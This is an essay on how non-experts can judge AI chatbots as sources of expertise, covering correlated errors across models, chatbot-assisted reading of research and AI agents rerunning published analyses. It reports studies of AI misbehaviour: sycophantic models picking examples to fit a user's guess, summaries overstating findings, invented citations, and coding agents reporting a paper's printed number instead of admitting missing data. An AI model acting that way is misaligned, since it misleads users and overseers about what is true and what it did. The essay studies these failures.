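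- **Lost grounds.** A person who drops their own reasons can usually reconstruct something of a human expert's. A doctor who defers to a diagnostic system may be left with a verdict and no reasons at all.

Much of this depends on the premise that AI systems give no reasons that a user can access. This is true of many programs that classify medical scans, the kind of system Lange uses as an example. It is no longer true of language models, which will give reasons for almost anything on request. For example, when ChatGPT pointed out the sorting error in Moretti's code, it gave a reason that anyone able to run the code could confirm.

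A language model may not have reached its answer through the reasons it gives. A specialist can ignore this, because a sound argument is first-order evidence whatever its source. An outsider often can't tell a sound argument from an unsound one, so an explanation may only make a wrong answer more convincing to them. The objection about lost grounds is therefore weaker for language models than Lange supposes, but the danger that users will think the system infallible may be greater.

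Lange proposes that you defer to a recognised AI authority unless

1. the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system;
2. there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
3. a human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees with it;
4. you have reasons of your own that it plausibly didn't consider.

He presents this as a total evidence view, but in practice it comes close to Grundmann's version of preemption, which also lets you keep any evidence the expert lacks. When none of the four conditions applies, both philosophers tell you to defer.

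The condition about validation alone gives the reader of the invented trial enough reason not to defer to the chatbot, because nobody has tested how well it judges whether treatments with one favourable trial turn out to work. Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities, though he thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close when they have passed rigorous clinical validation and let doctors question unusual results. The condition about recurring errors is harder to apply, because a single user sees too few answers to notice a pattern.

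### Goldman's tests applied to a chatbot

Goldman's five kinds of evidence for choosing between experts don't work equally well for language models, and argument is the least useful. Answering every objection suggests that a person knows the subject, but a chatbot answers every objection instantly, whether it is right or wrong. Anderson's test for people who ignore refutations would catch few chatbots for the same reason. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a post and discussion on a website for philosophers, adds that an expert's choice of words is itself evidence, and that generated prose lacks this evidence.

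A language model's closest equivalent to a credential is its place in a ranking. Some rankings use one model to mark the answers of others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge model overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also understates the accuracy of better models, because it marks their right answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. This is Nguyen's problem of needing expertise to recognise an expert, and it makes a high mark from another model a poor credential. Rankings that use an answer key prepared by people avoid this problem.

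Such rankings are a kind of track record, the test that Goldman thinks may be best. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, give language models far longer records than most human experts have. According to Kim, Gu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro achieved perfect scores on the AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. But they point out that a model that scores 99.9 per cent could still fail 1,000 questions in a million, and that the failures of several capable models on school mathematics problems were systematic, not random. If all 1,000 failures fell among 2,000 questions of one type, someone with a question of that type would be relying on a source that is wrong half the time.

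Wording can also affect a model's answers. Lange cites evidence that some models' answers to multiple-choice questions depend on the order of the options. Benchmark questions also need known answers, so they don't test a model on the open questions that people turn to new research to answer. The best record for the reader's purpose would be a list of correct predictions, made before the later trials took place, about which treatments would succeed.

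Interests are easier to judge. AI companies want to sell their models, so their reports of high scores deserve somewhat less trust, as do drug companies' analyses of their own drugs. Magnus also doubts that AI companies would want to make the changes that might address his concerns. But a chatbot's developer probably has no stake in the invented treatment, whereas a specialist who works for the manufacturer does. The chatbot may still pass on the manufacturer's bias if most of the text about the treatment came from the manufacturer.

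### When models agree

An outsider can easily put the same question to three chatbots. If the chatbots tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources.

Kim, Garg and colleagues studied the answers of more than 350 models. One of their sources was a public leaderboard on which 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more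 capable. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and would attract people too.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. The models had to pick the better of two responses in each of 400 pairs, and each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n models with an average correlation of ρ, it is

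n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4.

The effect on a reader's confidence follows from another formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to analyse false claims that two models both accept. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each answer 8 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrongly, and yes and no are equally likely before either model is asked. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both models are wrong about 4.8 per cent of the time and both are right about 88.8 per cent of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if their errors were independent. Someone who is 92 per cent sure after asking one model should be only about three percentage points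 surer if the second agrees.

The same is true of larger panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and their majority did hardly better than the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected of equally accurate independent voters.

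These studies may overstate how much the models' errors overlap, because the answer keys contain mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from different companies shared confident errors on graduate-level science questions, and it lists flawed questions among the possible causes. When the key has the wrong answer to a question, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error. This matters most for very accurate models, which make few real errors. Suppose 4 per cent of a key's answers were wrong and two models' real errors were independent. If each model disagreed with the key on 8 per cent of questions, their apparent errors would still have a correlation of about 0.43. Nobody knows how much of the 0.56 comes from mistakes in the keys.

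*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made when forecasting the outcomes of 568 questions. These correlations also need caution, because when something unexpected happens, all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction, so their errors would correlate even if they never shared any information. The paper suggests that the models' shared training text and their similar design and use of human feedback may also contribute.

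Choosing models from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models that anyone can download, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The formula explains why, since about half of these joint errors came from the models' individual error rates, which would have produced some overlap even with no correlation. An outsider who wants a second opinion should therefore care more about how accurate the other model is than about which company made it.

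The evidence is more encouraging when models work separately and have many possible answers to choose from. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge to a panel of models from different companies, each working without seeing the others' work. Liu reports how often the whole panel gave the same wrong answer and how often the most common answer was right. The panel can't have been unanimously right more often than its most common answer was right, so these two figures set a minimum for the share of unanimous answers that were wrong.

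| Test | Most common answer right | All gave the same wrong answer | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 70% | 0% | none |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 43% | 0% | none |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 37% | 3% | at least 7% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 46% | 14% | at least 23% |

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, and this panel did far worse on the 2025 problems than the models with perfect scores, so the results may not hold for stronger models. The pattern still makes sense, because an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and models that make different mistakes usually reach different numbers. The other two tests are multiple choice, so models that make different mistakes are more likely to choose the same wrong answer.

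Whether a treatment works is a yes-or-no question, so any two models that get it wrong must give the same answer. In the invented case, the models would also all be relying on the same single trial, as the specialists are. The reader would learn more by asking several chatbots for a figure that could take many values, such as the number of patients who dropped out, and then looking it up in the trial report.

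An outsider could easily try one method from Gorbett and colleagues' study, which is to ask a model separately whether a claim is true and whether its opposite is true. They give the example of asking whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and an outsider can see this without knowing the right answer. Depending on the test, such contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. The method missed the rest because the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, without contradiction.

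## Use a language model to read research

Suppose a second team has repeated the invented trial, and the reader asks a chatbot how it went. The reader has to phrase the question, the chatbot has to find the right material and report it correctly, and the reader has to draw the right conclusion from the answer. Researchers have measured failures at each of these steps, and a chatbot that does well at one may still leave its user misinformed.

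### What the user asks

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to play the patient in medical scenarios that doctors had written. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

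| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot did better at naming conditions than people with one; their odds of success were 1.76 times as high. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

Much of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73 per cent of the time, because they often lacked facts from the full scenario. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's opening message left out important information, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answer could be.

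*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between test cases, which are already well described when a model receives them, and real questions, which aren't. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In an old study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

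Someone asking about research has a similar problem. An outsider who asks a chatbot "Does the treatment work?" may not know that the answer depends on which patients are treated, what the treatment is compared with, and for how long. Giving the chatbot the trial report supplies most of these details, but not the reader's own circumstances.

All three models in the experiment are now old. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested later ones on 112 cases, without users. GPT-4o chose the right level of urgency in 42.0 per cent of cases, GPT-5 in 45.5 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 42.9 per cent. That is hardly any progress on one narrow task, but the test didn't measure whether people get more out of newer models, which might be better at asking for missing information.

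### What the model retrieves

A chatbot with access to the web may not use it. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, sent 380 requests to gpt-5.4-mini through the developer interface. The model searched the web for only half of them and gave substantial answers to the rest without sources. In the products that the public uses, only 7.3 per cent of answers had no citations. If an answer about a recent trial lists no sources, it may contain nothing newer than the model's training text.

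When a model does search, it may miss most of the literature. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had earlier led a review of every article the reviewers could find that mentions the plume, 102 in total, which gave the researchers a list to check the tools against. They asked five tools running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 to find these articles. The best tool found 42, the worst found 7, and all five together found 57. Eighteen of the articles discuss the plume in depth, and each tool found between 4 and 12 of those.

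The main obstacle was access to the articles, rather than the models' abilities. When the researchers logged in to their university library, one tool found 82 articles instead of 42, and another found 79 instead of 15. One tool also found none of the American Meteorological Society's articles, which are free after a year, because the society's website blocked the tool's automated requests. The tools found 78 per cent of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48 per cent of those from 1995 to 2019.

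Most outsiders have no university login, so their chatbot will tend to work from papers that are recent and free. It could easily miss an old study that refuted a claim. If it can open only a paper's abstract, it may also take the findings to be stronger than the full paper suggests. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model usually interpreted the main result as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. The study tested only one model and one publisher's journals.

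The sources a model finds also depend on the search service. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that Reddit and YouTube were among the most common results in ChatGPT's and Grok's searches but never appeared in Claude's. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above the ordinary results, for 3,611 health questions. The overviews cited only 44 per cent of the top five ordinary results. They relied more on commercial health sites and less on universities and governments.

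### Whether the citations support the answer

Chatbots were once notorious for inventing references, but they now do it much less often. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten systems, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3 and 13 per cent of the links they gave led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so the pages had probably never existed. The two "deep research" tools, which run many searches and write a long report, gave such links more often on average than the ordinary chatbots. The later study of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek searches found that 1 to 2 per cent of links were invented, and Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented articles in the searches and summaries they scored.

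A more common problem now is that the cited page exists but doesn't support the sentence citing it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared about 98,000 claims in the overviews with the pages cited for them. Like the two studies of web searches and health questions, it used an automatic checker and tested the checker against human judgment.

| Audit | What it compared | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
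| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | claims on general subjects with the cited pages | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | cited statements on health with the cited pages | about 43% |
| *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* | chatbots' claims with every page their searches returned | at least 15–20% |

The health questions were long and often complicated, and the audits used different checkers, so the subject matter may not explain the whole gap between 11 and 43 per cent. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. A further 21 per cent of all statements in the health overviews were factual claims with no citation.

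A statement that its citation doesn't support may still be true, since the model can give the right answer but cite the wrong page. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well an overview's citations supported it and how accurate it was by doctors' standards. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no significant relation, across six models, between how often a model cited sources and how often it was right. GPT-5 gave a source in 98 per cent of its answers and was right in 85 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro gave one in 85 per cent and was right in 94 per cent. The study of chatbot searches, however, found that claims with no support in any retrieved page were less accurate than the rest. An outsider is therefore better off checking whether the cited page supports a particular claim than counting citations.

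### Summaries that go further than the paper

A summary can cite the right paper and still claim more than the paper does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

- dropping the limits on who or what it covers, so that a result about certain patients becomes a statement about patients in general;
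- moving from the past tense to the present, so that "reduced" becomes "reduces";
- turning a finding into a recommendation.

Twenty of 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one after a plain request for a summary and after a request with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
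|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions. For most of the other models, asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely. The researchers also compared summaries of full medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

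One abstract reported that two particular doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, and had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes. The count also includes less serious cases, such as summaries that changed only the tense. A broader conclusion may be correct if other studies support it, but a reader who wants to know what one trial showed needs the limits that the summary left out.

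Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested newer models for a related fault, changing how certain a finding sounds. When they asked models to rewrite single findings as newspaper sentences, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 46 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70 per cent. Gemini usually made the finding sound more certain, and so did Claude by a smaller margin. GPT-5.4 did so in only 15 per cent of cases and more often made it sound less certain. Newspaper versions written by people changed the certainty in 24 per cent of cases, though those writers had more context and weren't doing the same task.

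In another test, with smaller models, the researchers added instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the certainty of the original. This reduced the changes from 64 to 42 per cent. The remaining changes overstated and understated the finding about equally often. That removes the bias from a large collection of summaries, but someone reading one summary still can't tell whether it overstates the finding.

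Models have even more trouble when they have to combine many papers. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume and asked which ones discussed it in depth. The tools found all 18 that did, but they also picked between 34 and 66 of the 84 that only mention it in passing. The tool using GPT-5.6 Sol picked 84 articles in total, and only 18 of them (21 per cent) discussed the plume in depth. An outsider who relied on such a list would think that scientists had studied the subject much more than they have.

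The same tools then wrote reviews of the literature under instructions not to call anything a consensus unless the articles showed one. One of them, Google's NotebookLM, still reported "absolute consensus", and an expert on storms who scored the reviews objected. Since much of the best advice to outsiders is to look for a consensus, a false report of one is a serious mistake. Another review described the plume as warm and moist, when it is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the articles contain the same mistake, so checking the citation wouldn't have exposed it.

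### What the user takes from the answer

Even when a model gives a correct answer, the user may not use it. In the medical experiment, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but participants named one in only about a third of their final answers. So at least half the time, participants didn't use a correct suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were right. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39 per cent were right, so they were only slightly better than the models at separating good suggestions from bad ones, as we should expect of people with no medical training.

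Outsiders also interpret research conclusions more broadly than researchers do. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate how widely research conclusions applied, on a scale of 1 to 5. Some conclusions were generics, which are general statements without a word like "some" or "most", such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople rated these about 0.3 points higher than psychologists did and about 0.5 points higher than biomedical researchers did. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than the laypeople's.

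The researchers then asked how best to report a significant result with a medium-sized effect. Most people (64 per cent) chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6 per cent chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 per cent of the time. So a chatbot may leave out a limit on a finding, and a lay reader may then take the broader sentence to apply to more people than a researcher reading it would.

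### When the model agrees with the user

Training chatbots to be helpful also makes them tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. This can mislead people even when everything the chatbot says is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, using examples from an AI system. When the system was a GPT model with its default behavior, people found the rule less often and became more confident in their wrong guesses.

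This happened because the model chose examples to fit the user's guess. Suppose the rule is that the numbers must rise, and you guess that they must be rising even numbers. If a helper offers only sequences like 4, 8, 10, each one will seem to confirm your guess. But you would get such examples whether your guess was right or wrong, so their likelihood ratio is 1, and a hundred of them should not change your confidence. Likewise, if you ask a chatbot for studies showing that a treatment works, you may get a list of real studies, but it should hardly change your confidence in the treatment, because your request excluded studies that didn't show it works.

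Sycophancy doesn't always do this much damage. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people who consulted a measurably sycophantic model became more accurate on average when a question had a correct answer, and that their choices moved closer together. Making the model more sycophantic reduced this convergence. People who used the model also became more confident, which is good only when they are right. These results are compatible with the rule experiment, where the harm came from which examples people saw, because a model that can give the correct answer can improve people's judgment even if it flatters them. A new and disputed finding is more like the rule experiment, since there is no settled answer for the model to give.

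### Where models read well

Language models are best at extracting specific facts from a paper they have in full. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts at answering structured questions about papers on how microbes cause cancer. The models rarely made things up, but were weaker at criticising methods and noticing contradictions.

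The later test on the Spanish plume found much the same division. All 201 supporting quotations from the tools using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 appeared word for word in the cited articles, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. Two experts scored the tools' reviews without knowing which tool had written each one, and found them largely accurate but not very insightful.

A chatbot with the full report is therefore a good way for the reader of the invented trial to find out how many patients dropped out, what the main outcome was and where in the report to find both. It can find these facts faster than most outsiders could. Asking it whether the trial was good is much riskier, because the reader can't easily check the answer.

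### A replication the reader hasn't seen

The reader put the chance that the treatment works at 39 per cent after the first trial. A successful replication by an unbiased team would raise it to 91 per cent. But suppose the reader hasn't seen the second team's report and has only the chatbot's answer that the replication succeeded, and that the chatbot gives this answer in 95 per cent of cases where a replication succeeded and 10 per cent where it didn't.

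A replication succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the treatment works and 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The probability that the chatbot reports a success is therefore

- if the treatment works, 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78;
- if it doesn't, 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.1425.

The likelihood ratio is 0.78/0.1425, or about 5.5, whereas the replication itself would have given a ratio of 16. The odds rise from 0.64 to about 3.5, a probability of 78 per cent.

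False reports of success account for nearly all of the reduction in the estimate. Useless treatments seldom succeed in a replication, so two thirds of the successes that the chatbot reports for them are its own mistakes. If it never missed a real success, the estimate would still be 78 per cent. The estimate would be about 90 per cent if the chatbot wrongly reported a success for only 1 per cent of unsuccessful replications, and 61 per cent if it did so for 30 per cent of them.

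The reader can remove this uncertainty by opening the second team's report. Given what the chatbot said, there is an 83 per cent chance that the replication succeeded. If the reader finds that it did, the estimate rises to 91 per cent, because the chatbot's mistakes no longer matter. If the reader finds that it failed, the estimate falls to 12 per cent. Checking the report therefore prevents a serious mistake about one time in six. The reader doesn't need to follow the statistics, only to recognise whether the trial met its main goal, which the report should state near the beginning.

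### A procedure for reading with a chatbot

These steps deal with the failures above in the order in which they arise. Some have better evidence behind them than others.

1. **Put the question neutrally.** Ask what trials of the treatment found, in which patients and compared with what, and don't reveal which answer you hope for. This is plausible, because models tend to fit their answers to the user's view, but neither sycophancy experiment establishes that neutral wording is enough. Asking separately about a claim and its opposite, which Gorbett and colleagues did test, catches only some errors.

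2. **Ask for the strongest evidence against the answer.** In the rule experiment, people who saw random examples had to face cases that their guesses couldn't explain, and a request for contrary evidence may have a similar effect. That is an inference, not a tested result. A chatbot can also find something to say against any claim, including that HIV causes AIDS, so ask whether specialists take the objection seriously and look for a source that says so.

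3. **Open the sources that carry the conclusion.** An answer may cite 20 pages, but usually only one or two of them would change your mind if they turned out to say something else. Researchers have tested part of this step. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share that didn't work fell below 1 per cent. The tool can't tell whether a working page supports the claim, so you have to look for the sentence that does. The gain from 78 to 91 per cent is a calculation, and it assumes that you read the result correctly. If you can't get past a paywall, try a library, since access made a large difference in the test on the Spanish plume.

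4. **Compare the claim's scope with the paper's.** Check who took part, how long the study lasted, what the treatment was compared with and how firmly the researchers state their conclusion. If the paper says the treatment reduced symptoms over 12 weeks in adults with mild disease, "the treatment works" leaves out most of that. Peters and Chin-Yee found many such differences by comparing the texts, but they didn't test whether laypeople can spot them. Instructions to the model are a poor substitute. Telling it to preserve certainty helped only partly, and telling older models to avoid inaccuracies often made their summaries broader.

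## Use AI to rerun an analysis or check a proof

Opening the sources tells the reader of the invented trial what the researchers reported, but not whether the report is right. Finding that out takes a counter-study, which used to mean months of skilled work. AI agents, which are language models that can write programs, run them and fix what goes wrong, now do some of this work in minutes. How much they help an outsider depends on which of four jobs they do:

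- rerun the authors' own code on the authors' data;
- rebuild the analysis by writing new code from the paper's description and running it on the same data;
- test robustness by trying defensible alternatives, such as excluding different patients;
- collect new data.

### Rerunning the authors' code

The largest experiment with people used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven events between February and November 2024, at which 288 researchers worked in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science article, look for coding errors and propose further tests. The organisers had already reproduced the results themselves. They randomly assigned each team to work without AI, to use ChatGPT as it liked, or to let ChatGPT lead.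 Members of the AI-led teams were not supposed to read the article, the data or the code. They passed the files to ChatGPT and followed its guidance.

| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

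AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as teams without AI but found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the claim under test. The experiment doesn't establish why, but people may read code less closely once a chatbot has got it running. The AI-led teams raised no more false alarms than the others, so their main weakness was missing real errors. The average team across all three groups missed about 85 per cent of the known errors, so an outsider should get little reassurance from hearing that somebody looked at the code and found nothing.

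By early 2026, agents could run the code themselves. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, got 93 per cent right, and Codex, using GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62 per cent. Codex often failed to get the code running, for example when the code referred to a folder that existed only on the authors' computer.

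Ten of the tasks were impossible because the data or code were missing. When the agents had only the files, both recognised this every time. When they also had the paper, Claude Code recognised it 63 per cent of the time and Codex 90 per cent, and they tended to report the number printed in the paper instead. When the researchers also told the agents to look for analyses that matched the published results, Claude Code recognised it 70 per cent of the time and Codex 60 per cent. Having the paper was enough to cause the problem for Claude Code, and the instruction made it no worse.

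Ten tasks are a small sample, but the precaution they suggest is easy to take. An outsider can give the agent the data and code, withhold the paper's results, and compare the numbers afterwards. Another reason to do this is that, in the same study, both agents did worse on an older set of social science tasks when the researchers hid the papers' titles and authors. Claude Code's score fell from 100 to 89 per cent, and Codex's from 100 to 76.5 per cent.

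Missing files prevent more reruns than the limitations of AI agents do. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, sampled 384 studies published in three leading political science journals between 2010 and 2025. Of these, 109 had no files to download and another 24 had restricted data. Xu and Yang used a system in which Claude organised the work and dealt with obstacles while fixed programs did the calculations. It fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251 studies, or 94 per cent. One paper with 25 scripts took less than four minutes. The estimated share of all papers that the system could reproduce rose from 30 to 80 per cent after the journals adopted rules on sharing data.

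Xu and Yang compared only the estimated sizes of effects, not their standard errors, which measure how uncertain the estimates are. A paper could therefore pass with a wrong p-value.

Even a complete match adds little to the case for a finding. Of the 440 favourable reports in the earlier table for 1,000 treatments, 240 came from null results that researchers reported as positive, for instance by switching to a secondary outcome. Rerunning the code for the switched outcome will reproduce the published number. If coding errors are rare, a successful rerun leaves the reader's estimate at about 39 per cent. Rerunning Moretti's code would have repeated the sorting error and given roughly his published estimate. A rerun also can't expose data that were bad from the start, the kind of problem Cantoni looked for in the archives.

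### Rebuilding the analysis from the paper

Rebuilding an analysis catches more, because someone who writes new code is unlikely to repeat the original programming mistakes. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents on 48 economics and political science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The agents received the data and a description of the methods, but not the paper, its results or its code. The best agent, running on GPT-5.4, got the direction of the effect right for 91 per cent of the estimates it produced. Guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the agent's estimates fell within the original's margin of error.

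Vague papers caused more of the mismatches than the agents did. One paper didn't say which number in the data stood for the Democrats, so one agent assumed 100 and another assumed 200, which was correct. An outsider who sees only a mismatch can't tell whether the agent, the paper or the original code is at fault. Running the same agent again may also give a different answer. When Kohler and colleagues repeated 20 papers with two agents, about half of the estimates differed significantly from one run to the next, although the overall quality of each table changed little.

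*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, October 2026) extended the test to medicine. It divided the findings of 20 papers that used a large American cancer registry into 2,190 single claims, such as the average age of patients with a rare breast cancer. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its own code for each paper and reproduced 77.4 per cent of the claims. A number counted as reproduced if it came within 5 per cent of the published one. The rate for individual papers ranged from 53 to 99.5 per cent.

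The researchers traced 251 of the 420 failures to problems with the data, which arose partly because the registry has revised its records and no longer releases some older datasets. They attributed only 48 failures to the agent, about 2 per cent of all the claims. A failure to reproduce an old medical result is therefore weak evidence against it.

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the papers and data, but not the original code, for 180 studies from the SCORE programme. Claude produced a usable estimate for 169. It reached the original conclusion in 80 per cent of these, but came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in only 24 per cent. For some studies, Claude used data from a replication because the original data were unavailable, which accounts for part of the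 discrepancy.

On 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the agent agreed with the original conclusion 95 per cent of the time, and the people 83 per cent. This doesn't show that the agent is the better analyst, because one that always answered "supported" would have scored 100 per cent. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the agent may have followed the paper's analysis more closely than the people did. But removing the description of the methods made little difference, since the agent recovered 22 per cent of the effects from the abstract and data alone, compared with 24 per cent when it also had the description.

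There is less evidence from other sciences. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (Thareja, Ruth and colleagues, 2026) reproduced one case each in computer networking, molecular dynamics and genomics. An AI assistant reduced the effort by a factor of four to six, but people had to intervene where nobody had written down the order of the analysis steps.

### Why the success rates differ

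| Study | Job | Models | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues | rerunning | GPT-4, GPT-4o | 37% of AI-led teams |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | rerunning | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% of tasks |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | rerunning | GPT-5.3-Codex | 62% of tasks |
| Xu and Yang | rerunning | Claude | 62% of all papers, 94% of those with usable files |
| Kohler and colleagues | rebuilding | GPT-5.4 (best agent) | 91% of estimates in the right direction |
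| Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues | rebuilding | GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% of claims |
| Holtdirk and colleagues | rebuilding | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% of conclusions, 24% of effect sizes |

The age of the models explains part of the gap between 37 and 93 per cent. On the hardest level of CORE-Bench, a test that Alizadeh and colleagues cite, the best agent in 2024 used GPT-4o and solved 19 per cent of the tasks, while a later one using Claude Opus 4.1 solved 51 per cent. But people in the 2024 experiment also had to pass everything through a chat window, and its organisers call their 37 per cent a lower bound. Models of about the same age can differ widely too, as Claude Code and Codex did.

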